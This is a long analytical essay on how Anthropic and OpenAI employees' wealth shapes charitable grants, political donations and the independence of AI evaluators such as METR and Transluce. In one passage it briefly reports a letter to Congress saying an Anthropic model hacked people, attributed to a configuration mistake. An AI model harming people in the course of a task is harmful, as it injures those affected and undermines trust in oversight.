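The right-hand column covers Timaeus, Apollo, ChinaTalk, Aschenbrenner's benchmark, Perez's four grants, and three grants that Ngo made as a regrantor. It excludes the support for MATS. The amounts for Timaeus, Apollo and ChinaTalk are the full totals, including contributions from regrantors who didn't work at a lab.

Lab-style work accounts for 73% of the money in the right-hand column and none in the left-hand column. This difference doesn't establish that lab employees are more adventurous with their own savings. Ngo alone supplied almost two thirds of the money in the left-hand column. In the right-hand column, Timaeus and Apollo account for two thirds of the lab-style total, and both are included because Manifund chose to advertise them as successes. Nobody has drawn a representative sample of what Hubinger and Hume funded.

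Manifund's *Where regrantors give* allows a better comparison within a single round, because it lists every grant from April 2025 to June 2026. Perez and Ngo directed about $230,000, including $10,000 (4%) to clearly lab-style work. Four regrantors from organizations other than labs (Marius Hobbhahn, Thomas Larsen, Gavin Leech and Lauren Mangla) directed about $450,000, including roughly $65,000 (14%) to such work. Counting every unclear grant as lab-style would reverse the comparison, to about 50% for the first pair and 25% for the other four. Most of the pair's increase comes from one $100,000 grant to Apart Research, which runs weekend events where newcomers try out safety experiments. Ngo has since said he would give it about half as much.

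This round provides no good evidence that regrantors with lab backgrounds favor lab-style work more than other regrantors do, but two people are far too few to rule it out.

The four outsiders differ more from one another than the two groups do. Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, gave about 58% of his money to lab-style work, much of it for software that other researchers use to run evaluations. The other three together gave about 5% of theirs. Hobbhahn had no lab job, but his work is testing frontier models, so his grants fit the familiarity argument. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, fits it less well. Less than a quarter of his roughly $450,000 was clearly lab-style, and his biggest grant by far was $200,000 to Forethought.

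Almost nobody in the round paid for campaigns to restrain AI development. The two clearest cases were grants from Ryan Kidd, the head of MATS, who gave $5,000 to Evitable and $10,000 to an attempt to persuade influential people to support an AI treaty between the United States and China. Together they make up less than 1% of about $2 million. Regrantors without lab jobs neglected this work almost as completely as lab employees did, so lab employees' jobs or shares cannot fully explain the neglect. Part of the explanation must be what the wider community believes or whom Manifund invites.

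Manifund has acknowledged the second possibility. *Who we'd like as regrantors*, its wish list for 2026, says that many past grants focused on technical safety and that Manifund would like to broaden toward policy and advocacy. The list includes six Anthropic employees, among them Perez and Hubinger, as well as Michael Trazzi, who organizes protests against the AI race. Not everyone on the list has agreed to take part. If Trazzi does, and Anthropic staff donate to the shared fund, some of the staff's money could go to people protesting outside their office.

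### How private donors may differ

Private gifts could favor the labs much more than public ones do, or much less. Manifund says it publishes every grant and tells people who want to make a sensitive one to use another funder. An Anthropic employee who wanted to support a group that condemns Anthropic would have good reason to follow that advice. The public record would then understate how willing lab donors are to fund the labs' critics.

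However, donor-advised funds may push giving toward lab-style work. Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* points out that most of these funds pay only established charities, so a researcher without an organization has to find a charity willing to receive the money for them. Ngo paid cash, so he could back individuals whose thinking he admired. An Anthropic employee with $2 million in a donor-advised fund will find it much easier to make one large grant to a well-known research group. Such groups do a lot of lab-style work, so the employee's giving might lean that way even if they shared Ngo's tastes.

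People who publish their gifts are also likely to be those who enjoy choosing them. Many Anthropic employees reportedly want a fund manager to choose for them. These employees won't publish posts about their research priorities, and their grants will reflect the manager's priorities.

The amounts limit what anyone can infer. If Anthropic employees' funds have granted even half of the $250 million they could turn into cash, those hidden grants total more than 200 times as much as the three OpenAI donors' gifts. If 80% of the hidden money went to lab-style research, adding every gift in the left-hand column and counting them all as something else would lower that share by less than half a percentage point.

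### Funders outside the labs

Jaan Tallinn invested early in Anthropic without joining its staff, so his giving helps separate the effect of owning shares from the effect of working at a lab. He is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose grants grew from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024. The fund matched Ngo's gift to Lightcone, and in late 2025 it offered to match $1.6 million of donations to MIRI, which campaigns against the AI race that Anthropic is part of. Tallinn has also funded work much closer to the labs' own, giving Epoch $600,000 in January 2025.

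Jaan Tallinn's example shows that someone can profit from Anthropic and still fund its opponents. It doesn't show that his shares have no effect on him, since nobody knows what he would have funded without them. He also had a fortune from Skype and other investments, and was already supporting MIRI, before Anthropic existed. His position differs from that of a founder whose whole fortune is Anthropic stock and who works with its staff every day.

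Tallinn has defended this kind of exposure, arguing that his giving rises with his net worth, so if AI progresses quickly, he will be richer when safety work needs the money most. This argument works for any cause that becomes more urgent as AI companies prosper, but it is weaker for a campaign that might slow them, because a donor who waits for the shares to rise may give too late.

The main backers of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the largest older funder, held a stake in Anthropic, so its grants can't show how donors without lab shares give. Even so, it funded varied work. Its mid-2025 grant list, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, includes research on AI safety and computational complexity theory at the University of Texas, $1.6 million for the policy group SeedAI, and $37,000 to improve a benchmark.

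The British government offers a clearer comparison because its spending on AI safety doesn't depend on lab shares. In 2024, its Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a program seeking mathematical guarantees about how AI systems will behave. Delaney, Guest and Williams found that the labs had done very little of that kind of work. But the government also funds the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for dangerous abilities and does a lot of research similar to the labs' own. A funder with no shares to protect can evidently see value in both kinds of research. The government has no equivalent program advocating a pause in AI development, though a government agency would be unlikely to run one.

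### Money for other causes

Much of the lab donors' money may go to causes other than AI safety. There is no reliable estimate of the share, because the founders have not said what they will fund and most employees cannot yet give much. The best available evidence is how charities working on other causes, and their funders, are preparing for the donations.

Pollard reports that Coefficient raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion in July 2026, saying it expected considerably more money for this kind of work. GiveWell's recommended charities mostly prevent deaths from diseases such as malaria. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has stockpiled cheap mobile phones so that it can reach more people if donations jump. The head of Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on the welfare of wild animals, expects "quite a bit" of new support for animal advocacy and has been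 in touch with a couple of Anthropic employees.

These hopes come from organizations that want donations, so they are weak evidence of how much donors will give. But the founders' history makes the hopes reasonable. Jared Kaplan recalls that when he and Dario Amodei were doctoral students, they spent a car ride to an event discussing how to investigate which charities did the most good. Transformer also expected much of the money given through GiveWell or Coefficient to go to bed nets, vaccines and similar causes, because those organizations allocate it according to their own research.

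Even a small percentage of these gifts would greatly increase funding for AI safety. At the November 23 share price, the employees' pledges and the match were worth about $70 billion. A tenth of that would be $7 billion, or 44 times Coefficient's record grant to Resolution. Donors could direct 90% of their giving to malaria prevention and animal welfare and still, as a group, decide what most AI safety researchers work on.

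### What the companies fund directly

Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund will probably add little to lab-style research outside the company, since Anthropic has decided to keep safety and interpretability work in-house. Anthropic says the fund could make large donations to traditional nonprofits, give payments to particular groups of people, or offer bolder help to workers whose jobs AI disrupts, a problem to which the company had already committed $200 million. The fund starts with 5% of shares, and the board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline.

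OpenAI's nonprofit has funded outside safety research on a small scale. *OpenAI Nonprofit Gave $7.5 Million in 2024 Before Restructuring*, a short news summary from AllMind AI, reports that most of that year's giving went to AI safety. This was before the restructuring that produced today's foundation. The largest grant was $1 million for a safety fund at the Meridian Institute, which has since announced that it is disbanding. More than a dozen universities received research grants in the hundreds of thousands of dollars, but it is unclear without the project titles how many of these grants were for lab-style research.

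The foundation now plans to spend far more, but a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum argues in *$1 billion is not enough* that $1 billion is still much too small for the size of the foundation's stake. It is less than 1% of Olson's figure of $130 billion. The critic worries that if OpenAI keeps growing quickly, the foundation could hand out $20 billion a year and still give away only a small part of what it will eventually own, with most of the giving coming after the years when safety research could have made the greatest difference.

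## What political donations show about policy preferences

Political donations are much better documented than charitable ones. US campaigns and super PACs must report the names and employers of people who give them more than $200, and the Federal Election Commission (FEC) publishes the lists. These lists are the best direct evidence of what lab staff want from government.

Unlike charitable gifts, these donations bring no tax deduction or donation match, and a donor may like a candidate for reasons unrelated to AI. The donors may also differ from their colleagues. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* counted 302 donations by Anthropic employees up to the end of March 2026, worth more than $880,000, or over $12,500 per donor. That implies about 70 donors at a company that had some 5,300 employees by the time it went public. Foreign nationals without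 permanent residence cannot legally donate, which rules out some staff at both labs.

### OpenAI's president against his own researchers

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, was an early backer of Leading the Future, a super PAC network formed in 2025 that opposes candidates who want stricter AI regulation. He and his wife, Anna, promised it $50 million. Each had given $12.5 million by June 30, 2026, according to *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026), an Inc. article that builds on reporting by Wired. The network says it supports federal rules and opposes only policies that would stifle innovation.

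Seven current OpenAI employees gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC created partly to counter Brockman's. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer, gave $200,000 of it. He also gave $200,000 to Dream NYC, a super PAC supporting Alex Bores, and $28,000 directly to three candidates. Bores, a New York assemblyman running for Congress, co-wrote the state's RAISE Act, which imposes safety and reporting duties on the largest AI developers. Cerón Uribe told Wired that four years of safety research could be wasted unless it led to rules that hold companies accountable.

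The Guardrails figure relies partly on the group's own account. When Wired published its report, the FEC filing confirmed a $5,000 gift from another researcher, Gabriel Wu, but the group said at least three employees would appear only in later disclosures. Cerón Uribe gave almost all of the money, and the other six together gave a little over $15,000.

Direct donations to candidates are a better guide to how many employees share a view, because the law limits each person to $3,500 per election, or $7,000 across a primary and general election. Contributors who listed OpenAI as their employer gave about $220,000 to Bores and two other candidates who favor AI safety rules, Scott Wiener in California and Manny Rutinel in Colorado. Many of OpenAI's largest direct donors appear to work on AI safety. One of them, Leo Gao, whose small research grants appear among the charitable gifts, gave the maximum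 to both Bores and Wiener.

In *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, published by the San Francisco news site Mission Local, Pho and Waldron (2026) compared the two companies using federal filings from January 2025 to June 2026. They found that Brockman's top-donating employees had given hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups backing him. The headline is an overstatement if read as a description of OpenAI's workforce, because most employees don't appear in the filings, and employees content with Brockman's politics have less reason to donate than those alarmed by them.

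Within those limits, the split is evidence against a simple link between owning a company's shares and funding its leaders' politics. Rules for the largest developers would apply to OpenAI, so these employees gave their own money to a cause that would probably lower the value of their shares, if it had any effect.

The critics' account of share prices can still explain Brockman's donations. A co-founder with a very large stake has far more to lose from regulation than a researcher does, and his donations are large enough to influence that regulation. But Dario Amodei also has a very large stake, and he gave to the other side. The size of a founder's stake therefore can't explain which side he gives to unless regulation would hurt OpenAI and help Anthropic, as people who accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture believe.

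The OpenAI donors also opposed their company's president, not strictly the company itself. In a statement on political advocacy, OpenAI says it has given nothing to super PACs or candidates, and that employees who donate speak for themselves. But OpenAI and Leading the Future weren't completely separate when the network began. For the article *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to Transformer that the network consulted Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global affairs chief, during its setup, but said he has no current involvement.

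### Brockman stops giving

Staff pressed Lehane about Leading the Future at a meeting in May. Four months later, Brockman told employees that he had no plans to give the second $25 million and called the matter "so much of a distraction", according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) describes the dispute using internal Slack messages and credits the staff for Brockman's decision.

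If Lovely is right, colleagues' disapproval did more to change Brockman's giving than any visible change in his finances. That supports the idea that workplaces shape donations, but these colleagues opposed the position that critics expect lab employees to defend. Their disapproval may not have been the only cause. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, describes an intense backlash. Brockman's stated reason was distraction, so his views may not have changed, and the network kept the first $25 million.

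### Anthropic's staff and chief executive

Amodei gave $1 million on May 4, 2026, to Public First, a super PAC that supports AI safeguards. The gift became news in mid-July, when *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported it. If Amodei holds an average founder's stake, his shares were worth about $21 billion in November, and $1 million is to him roughly what $5 is to someone with $100,000. The gift shows which side he favors but gives little indication of how much he would sacrifice for it.

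His employees gave more than he did. Transformer's tracker lists $5.29 million in individual donations from people who named Anthropic as their employer.

| Recipient | Amount | Kind of recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Public First | $3.15 million | Super PAC for AI safeguards |
| Dream NYC | $790,000 | Super PAC that supported Bores |
| Seven candidates' campaigns | $780,000 | Mostly Bores, Wiener and Rutinel |
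| AnthroPAC | $360,000 | Anthropic's staff-funded political committee |
| Defending Our Values, and Jobs and Democracy | $205,000 | Republican and Democratic super PACs allied with Public First |

Six people, including Amodei, gave all but $5,000 of the super PAC money and more than three quarters of the total. The largest employee gifts to Public First were $999,900 from Peter Lofgren, $500,000 from Shauna Kravec, $400,000 from Jan Leike and $250,000 from Nicholas Joseph. All $790,000 that Dream NYC received from Anthropic staff came from Daniel Ziegler, a machine learning researcher. The direct gifts show somewhat wider support. Anthropic employees gave Bores's campaign $263,000, which must have come from at least 38 people because each could give at most $7,000.

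News outlets reported different totals for the Public First gifts, partly because of one small donation. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic staff gave a super PAC millions* (2026), an automated comparison of press coverage, found four donors besides Amodei in FEC records, while several outlets counted five. It missed the fifth, Adam Jermyn, because it looked only at the forty largest gifts from Anthropic staff and he gave $5,000. With his gift, the employees' total is $2,154,900, which rounds to Mission Local's figure of $2.2 million.

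The tracker has larger gaps. According to Transformer's *About This Tracker*, it matches donors to companies by the employer they report, and it covers only selected committees with known ties to the AI industry, so gifts to other committees don't appear. Donors sometimes report the wrong employer. Transformer found one who had listed OpenAI on $17,500 of gifts after leaving for Anthropic in 2024. Federal records also leave out gifts to state campaigns. *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns* (Beale, 2026) describes gifts made while the state's lawmakers were considering AI safety rules.

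Nonprofits create the biggest gap in the donation records because a 501(c)(4), unlike a super PAC, can pass on money without naming its donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticizes the Public First network for doing this, and notes that Leading the Future's super PAC names all its donors but funds a nonprofit that does not. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that Public First Action, the network's 501(c)(4), gave nearly $10 million in a single reporting period to a super PAC that spent heavily on Bores. Some of that money could have come from lab employees, so the published totals for their donations are a minimum.

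### What Anthropic's own $40 million could pay for

None of Anthropic's corporate money could legally go toward electing Bores. The company gave Public First Action $20 million in February and another $20 million in July, and Anthropic (2026) says neither gift can be used to influence an election. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reports that the company revealed the restriction on the first gift only after a reporter asked whether the donation complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors. Until then, many outlets had assumed the money would fund the network's super PACs.

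The restricted money could still have increased Public First Action's election spending indirectly. A 501(c)(4) must generally keep election work below half of its spending. If the group had only $10 million from other donors, it could spend just under $5 million of that on elections. If it also had Anthropic's $20 million to spend on public education, it could spend all $10 million on elections, which would be a third of its total spending. The gift would then have roughly doubled what the group could legally spend on elections without paying for any campaign advertisements itself.

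### The race that Bores lost

Bores's primary on June 23 became the main contest between the two sides. Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million against him, and groups that favor AI safeguards spent more than $19 million for him. He narrowly lost to Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman, who said in his victory speech that he wouldn't take his cues from either company, Fortune (2026) reported.

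During the campaign, Jack Schlossberg, another candidate, called the race "a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic". Bores answered, in a statement published by Fortune (2026), that it was "one ideology versus another". The donations fit Bores's description better, because OpenAI employees supported him. But the money didn't come mainly from a popular movement among lab workers. Even if all the money Anthropic staff gave to Public First, Dream NYC and Jobs and Democracy had gone to help Bores, that plus Cerón Uribe's $200,000 would total about $4.2 million, less than a quarter of what outside groups spent for him.

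We can learn little about the donors' motives from Bores's defeat, but it makes future gifts to candidates like him more informative, because supporting them no longer looks like an easy way to win influence in Congress.

### Loyalty or belief

Mission Local describes Anthropic's workers and executives as walking "in lockstep" because both gave to the same committees. Anthropic publicly supports AI regulation, so a person who gives out of loyalty to the company would make the same donations as one who sincerely wants regulation.

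Employees had already given $401,250 to four candidates when Transformer counted in March 2026, two months before Amodei's gift to Public First, so they weren't simply copying him. They could still have been following the company, which endorsed California's SB 53 in 2025 and first donated to Public First Action in February 2026.

Comparing the staff with donors outside the labs is more useful. Employees of Redwood Research, the Alignment Research Center, Coefficient Giving and the careers charity 80,000 Hours also gave to Bores and Wiener. If shares or a job at Anthropic were driving the donations, like-minded people with neither should have given differently. The pattern fits the view that shared beliefs explain the giving, although Transformer doesn't publish enough about the outsiders to show whether they gave as large a proportion of their income.

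Leike's record supports the same conclusion. He left OpenAI after complaining that it put "shiny products" ahead of safety, and later gave $600,000 to the three super PACs in the Public First network. He acted on his concern about safety before he had any Anthropic shares to protect.

Donations to AnthroPAC come closest to measuring loyalty, because employees who give to it let a company committee choose the candidates. AnthroPAC received about 7% of the money in Transformer's count, a low share partly because it accepts at most $5,000 a year from each employee. By December 1 it had given $198,250 to candidates, according to Transformer.

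The gifts also count against the accusation of regulatory capture. Anthropic's employees spent over $1 million supporting the lawmaker who wrote the RAISE Act, which applies only to the largest developers, including Anthropic, and exempts most of its smaller competitors. The law could still help Anthropic indirectly, for example by making customers trust large developers more.

### The leaked bill

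Donors' loyalty can be distinguished from their beliefs only on policies where Anthropic and outside safety groups disagree. In autumn 2026, a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, calls it a variation on an existing proposal, the Frontier Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. It would have overridden so much state law that he doubted it was better than no bill.

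Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who investigates the companies, put the bill on a list of nine recent decisions that made him question what Anthropic stands for. He objected that the draft seemed intended to stop states from blocking dangerous uses of AI while making it extremely hard for the federal government to do so. His list also included a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that its model had hacked people because of a configuration mistake rather than misaligned goals, a claim the company later walked back.

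According to Mowshowitz's summary of his reply, Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the bill and the letter better, but defended its general strategy of staying at the frontier so that its safety practices put pressure on rivals to match them. He said Anthropic had supported SB 53 when that was politically dangerous, and had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. Mowshowitz agrees that the company's pro-safety decisions required sacrifices, but thinks other considerations forced it to make several of them.

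The dispute changes how some donations should be classified. Bores supports states' right to pass AI safety rules. A gift to him clearly fit Anthropic's position while the company was backing state laws, but on this issue it conflicts with the company's draft. It would be too strong to say that Anthropic staff have funded a position their company now opposes, because they gave before the draft was public, and a donor might support state laws now and still accept a good federal replacement.

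Gifts made after the leak would be a better test. If the employees who supported Bores later fund groups fighting Anthropic's version of the bill, loyalty can't be their motive. If they stop supporting defenders of state law without giving a reason, the critics' case becomes stronger. Public records can't yet settle this, because the largest gifts to Public First date from May and June, and even the latest fundraising total for AnthroPAC runs only to October 14.

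### Donors who oppose their own company

Transformer's tracker lists no donations from Anthropic employees to Leading the Future, or to any committee set up to campaign for an AI pause or a ban on AI that improves itself. A ban would be especially damaging to Anthropic, because using AI to build better AI is central to its plans, so donations to that cause would be unusually strong evidence that employees' policy views are independent of the company's interests.

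Their absence from the list is much weaker evidence of loyalty. The tracker follows committees tied to the AI industry, so it might miss a campaign against the industry. Groups such as PauseAI US are nonprofits, and gifts to them never appear in FEC records, so even a million-dollar gift from an employee would be missing from the data that shows the Public First gifts.

Some OpenAI staff came closer to opposing their own company by donating to Wiener's congressional campaign. People who listed OpenAI as their employer had given it about $53,000 by June 2026, according to Transformer's tracker. Wiener wrote SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that OpenAI's leaders publicly opposed, according to Mission Local. But he also wrote SB 53, and the donations don't show which bill the donors had in mind.

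Tom Brown, a founder of Anthropic, made the clearest departure from the usual pattern of donations at the company. *Anthropic’s Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand* (Shultz, 2026) reported in October that he gave $250,000 in 2026 to the Senate Leadership Fund, a super PAC that works to elect Republicans to the Senate. Brown's colleagues gave nearly $92,000 to two Democrats seeking a Senate seat in Michigan, so he and they may have been funding opposite sides of the same contest.

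Brown's gift doesn't oppose Anthropic, though, and may well have helped the company. The Pentagon announced in late February that it was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued in March. Brown's wife, Michelle Valentine, began donating to Republicans in April, and Brown has reportedly worked to improve Anthropic's relations with the White House. His three earlier federal donations, which totaled about $3,200, all went to Bernie Sanders or Democrats. Shultz considers the change conveniently timed. Brown's opinions may have changed, but his gift fits the company's needs at that moment better than it fits his earlier record.

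Tom Brown's donations also show how easily the usual sources miss a founder's politics. The tracker's list of recipients doesn't include the Senate Leadership Fund. A search of state databases found his $5,300 gift to Marsha Blackburn's campaign for governor of Tennessee, which Shultz describes in *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes* (2026).

### How the donation match discourages lobbying

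Anthropic's donation match covers only 501(c)(3) charities, so the same shares provide far more money for research than for lobbying or elections. Employees who want to change the law therefore face an obstacle unrelated to their opinions.

Suppose an employee has $100,000 in shares that were worth almost nothing when she received them, and she would pay a third of the gain in tax if she sold them. She can give the shares to a 501(c)(4) without paying that tax. To give to a super PAC, she would normally sell the shares, pay the tax and donate the remaining $67,000 or so.

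| Where the $100,000 in shares goes | Employee with the 3-to-1 match | Later hire with the 1-to-1 match |
|---|---|---|
| Research group, 501(c)(3) | $400,000 | $200,000 |
| Lobbying group, 501(c)(4) | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Super PAC, after tax | about $67,000 | about $67,000 |

An early employee would have to think that a dollar given to a super PAC did at least six times as much good as a dollar given to research to choose the super PAC. For a later hire, the threshold would be three times. The tax deduction for charitable gifts raises both thresholds.

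Early employees, who get the most generous match, therefore have the strongest reason to avoid funding political work, whatever they think of Anthropic. Nothing suggests that Anthropic designed the match to have this effect. Companies commonly match only gifts to charities, and a company that matched gifts to lobbying groups would itself be funding lobbying.

The match still allows for some policy work, because a 501(c)(3) can argue in public for regulation, or even for a halt to AI development. But the match makes it expensive to turn public support into votes in Congress.

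The match also has a ceiling. Once an employee reaches it, donating $100,000 of her shares provides the same amount to a charity as to a lobbying group, and only the tax deduction still favors the charity. Donors who care about legislation could use up the match on research and give the rest to advocacy. How they use their unmatched shares will therefore reveal more about their policy preferences than how they use their matched ones.

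The match makes the existing political gifts stronger evidence of conviction. If Lofgren qualified for the 3-to-1 match and hadn't reached his limit, the $999,900 he gave Public First could have provided about $4 million for charity, and more if he had to sell shares and pay tax to raise the cash. Employees who cared mainly about funding their company's kind of research would have had no reason to forgo the match.

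## Whether the money changes what recipients say

Recipients may censor themselves even when a donor has good motives. The leaders of safety groups know that Anthropic's founders and staff have billions of dollars to give away, and a leader who hopes for some of that money may soften a report or not sign a petition. This can happen without the donor asking for it or knowing about it.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

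On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, about 90 people published a short attack on the company called *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accuse Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. They also accuse it of using its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for regulation that suits it.

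The Center for AI Safety organized the statement. The signatories rarely agree about AI, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’*. They include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureate Oliver Hart, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Leaders of MIRI, the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI, Evitable and PauseAI also signed, as did Geoffrey Miller, who had predicted that Anthropic money would squeeze out people with views like his.

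Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, has said other safety groups agreed with the statement in private but feared for their relationships or future funding. He did not name the groups or describe any threat, and no group has publicly said it stayed silent for that reason.

A group can have this fear without being threatened. Suppose it thinks it has a 25% chance of receiving $2 million from Anthropic staff next year, and guesses that signing would halve that chance. Signing would then cost it $250,000 on average, about as much as a researcher costs. Its director could work this out alone and decline to sign without writing anything down, so the lack of documents is only weak evidence against Hendrycks's claim.

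But Hendrycks was describing other people's motives, and the groups had other reasons to decline. Some may think Anthropic is reckless but still safer than its rivals, and the statement does not attack those rivals by name. Others may not have wanted to be associated with the statement's other supporters. His claim also treats money and relationships as a combined influence. Someone who did not want to insult a friend at Anthropic would have stayed silent even if the friend had no shares to give away.

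The list of signatories fits his account in one respect. Transformer had expected MIRI, Evitable and PauseAI to get little money from Anthropic's staff, so their leaders had little to lose by signing. The heads of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and AVERI, which are more likely to attract such money, did not sign. But the same pattern would appear even if nobody had held back, because donors seldom fund people who condemn their work. Evaluators also have a professional reason not to sign, since a group that has publicly called a company unsafe would struggle to present its next test of that company as impartial.

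### Critics with money from Anthropic's investors

Geoffrey Irving signed the statement even though he is the chief scientist of Resolution, which received a record grant from Coefficient Giving, whose main backers invested early in Anthropic. His signature is hard to reconcile with a general fear of losing funding. But he may have found signing easier than most, since a group that already has its grant has less to fear than one still applying.

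MIRI is a second example. The fund of Jaan Tallinn, another early Anthropic investor, had offered it matching money, but its president, Nate Soares, still signed the statement and published a longer criticism the next day, *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). He argues that people who choose to build superintelligence because others would do it less safely have an even greater duty to change the circumstances that force that choice.

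Transformer, which Coefficient also funds, has reported critically on Anthropic's political giving. So money from Anthropic's investors does not reliably prevent criticism. However, Tallinn knew MIRI's views when he supported it, and critical reporting is Transformer's job. A young research group that gets much of its income from lab employees is in a weaker position to criticize their labs, especially if its work is to test those labs' models.

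Anthropic has not publicly answered the charge about funding. A spokesperson told Nolan, who was writing about the wider break with safety researchers, that the company tries to get AI companies to compete on safety. This responds to doubts about Anthropic's strategy but doesn't address whether groups are afraid to criticize the company.

### When the recipient tests the donor's employer

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy recommends that major AI companies have independent bodies review their safety claims. According to Transformer, it also requires that these reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. But as Karnofsky has acknowledged, Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the nonprofits best placed to do these reviews.

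If a third of an evaluator's income comes from Anthropic's staff, the evaluator has to worry about offending them, and its budget may shrink when their shares fall. This is true even though a donation is not a financial interest in the usual sense, since the recipient owns no part of the company and has no contract with it.

Transluce, a nonprofit that tests AI models and investigates incidents, is in almost exactly this position. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, last updated on November 3, 2026, discloses that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and another 6% from those of OpenAI employees. All of this employee money was unrestricted, so Transluce could spend it as it liked. Transluce took no money directly from AI developers that year.

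The gifts to Transluce are evidence against the prediction that lab employees will avoid paying for scrutiny. Like AVERI, Transluce could embarrass the donors' employers, and it has disclosed how much it depends on these gifts. But its work is similar to the labs' own research, so the gifts also fit the prediction that lab donors will fund what they know.

The percentages don't justify inferring that Transluce goes easy on Anthropic. A reasonable check would be to have evaluators with different funders run the same tests on Claude and on OpenAI's models. If Transluce's results for Claude were consistently milder than those of evaluators that refuse lab employees' money, while its results for OpenAI's models matched theirs, the funding would be a plausible explanation. This comparison might still miss influence on which tests Transluce chooses to run and publish.

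### The rules on gifts

METR has tightened its rules on donations from AI company employees. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, an earlier fundraising appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, METR was open to donations from individual lab employees as long as they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. The rule it described to Transformer in March 2026 still did not exclude gifts from ordinary lab employees. METR now refuses any donation made by or "at the direction of" employees of frontier AI companies, which includes grants that an employee recommends from a donor-advised fund.

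Apollo Research takes almost the opposite view of corporate money, arguing in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should normally charge companies a fair market price for their work. It refuses payment that depends on the result, and it takes no other grants or investments from organizations it evaluates. The published norms do not mention personal gifts from those organizations' employees.

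| Group | Rule on money from labs or their staff | Date |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Refuses gifts made or directed by frontier lab employees; has taken no money from AI companies | Late 2026 |
| Transluce | May accept both, and publishes the percentages each year | November 2026 |
| Apollo Research | Charges for evaluations; takes no other grants or investments from organizations it evaluates | November 2025 |
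| Epoch AI | Accepts money from large labs | March 2026 |
| Tarbell Center | Refuses money from frontier AI developers and currently from their employees | March 2026 |
| Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and MIRI | No published policy on gifts from lab employees | March 2026 |

The strictest of these rules leave out former employees. METR's ban refers to employees, and Transluce counts a donor as a "developer employee" only if the person worked for an AI developer when making the gift. Someone who leaves Anthropic with $20 million in shares could therefore give to Transluce days later without adding to the 32%. METR may refuse such gifts in practice. A former employee has no manager to please, but may have much more to gain or lose from the share price than a new hire whose gift METR would turn down.

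### Access, jobs and friendships

Refusing donations removes only one of an evaluator's ties to a lab. The companies METR assesses also give it significant free access to their models. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company equipment and access to internal tools, but kept the right to require redactions of some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR could not do this work from outside the company, and Anthropic can end the arrangement.

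*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR's ties to AI companies make it incapable of holding Anthropic to account. It quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works out of a research center that also hosts lab staff. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would generally have a conflict of interest.

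The prospect of a job may influence evaluators more than any donation. A gift to METR would pay for its work, whereas a job at Anthropic could make an individual evaluator rich. Bak-Coleman (2026) reports in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that one person who worked on METR's assessment of Anthropic before the company's listing was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR disclosed this. But the checklist it used, a standard called AEF-1, covers only whether evaluators work for the company during the assessment, so the recorded answer was "No".

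AEF-1 comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations. Bak-Coleman contrasts it with the rules of the journal PNAS, which treat competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Under a rule like that, an evaluator who had recently left a lab would have to disclose it.

These other ties make it harder to interpret an evaluator's silence. METR doesn't take gifts from Anthropic's staff, but if it published an unusually gentle report on Anthropic, the reason could still be that it wants to keep its desks in Anthropic's offices.

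### Money that passes through another funder

Groups that refuse money from lab employees may still get it from funders who profit from a lab. Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, is the most discussed case. Most of the dollar figures circulating for its Anthropic stake come from hostile critics such as Kevin Bass. A nonprofit took over the couple's stake in 2025. Its identity is undisclosed, according to Pollard, so outsiders cannot check whether Good Ventures controls the shares or whether the nonprofit has sold any.

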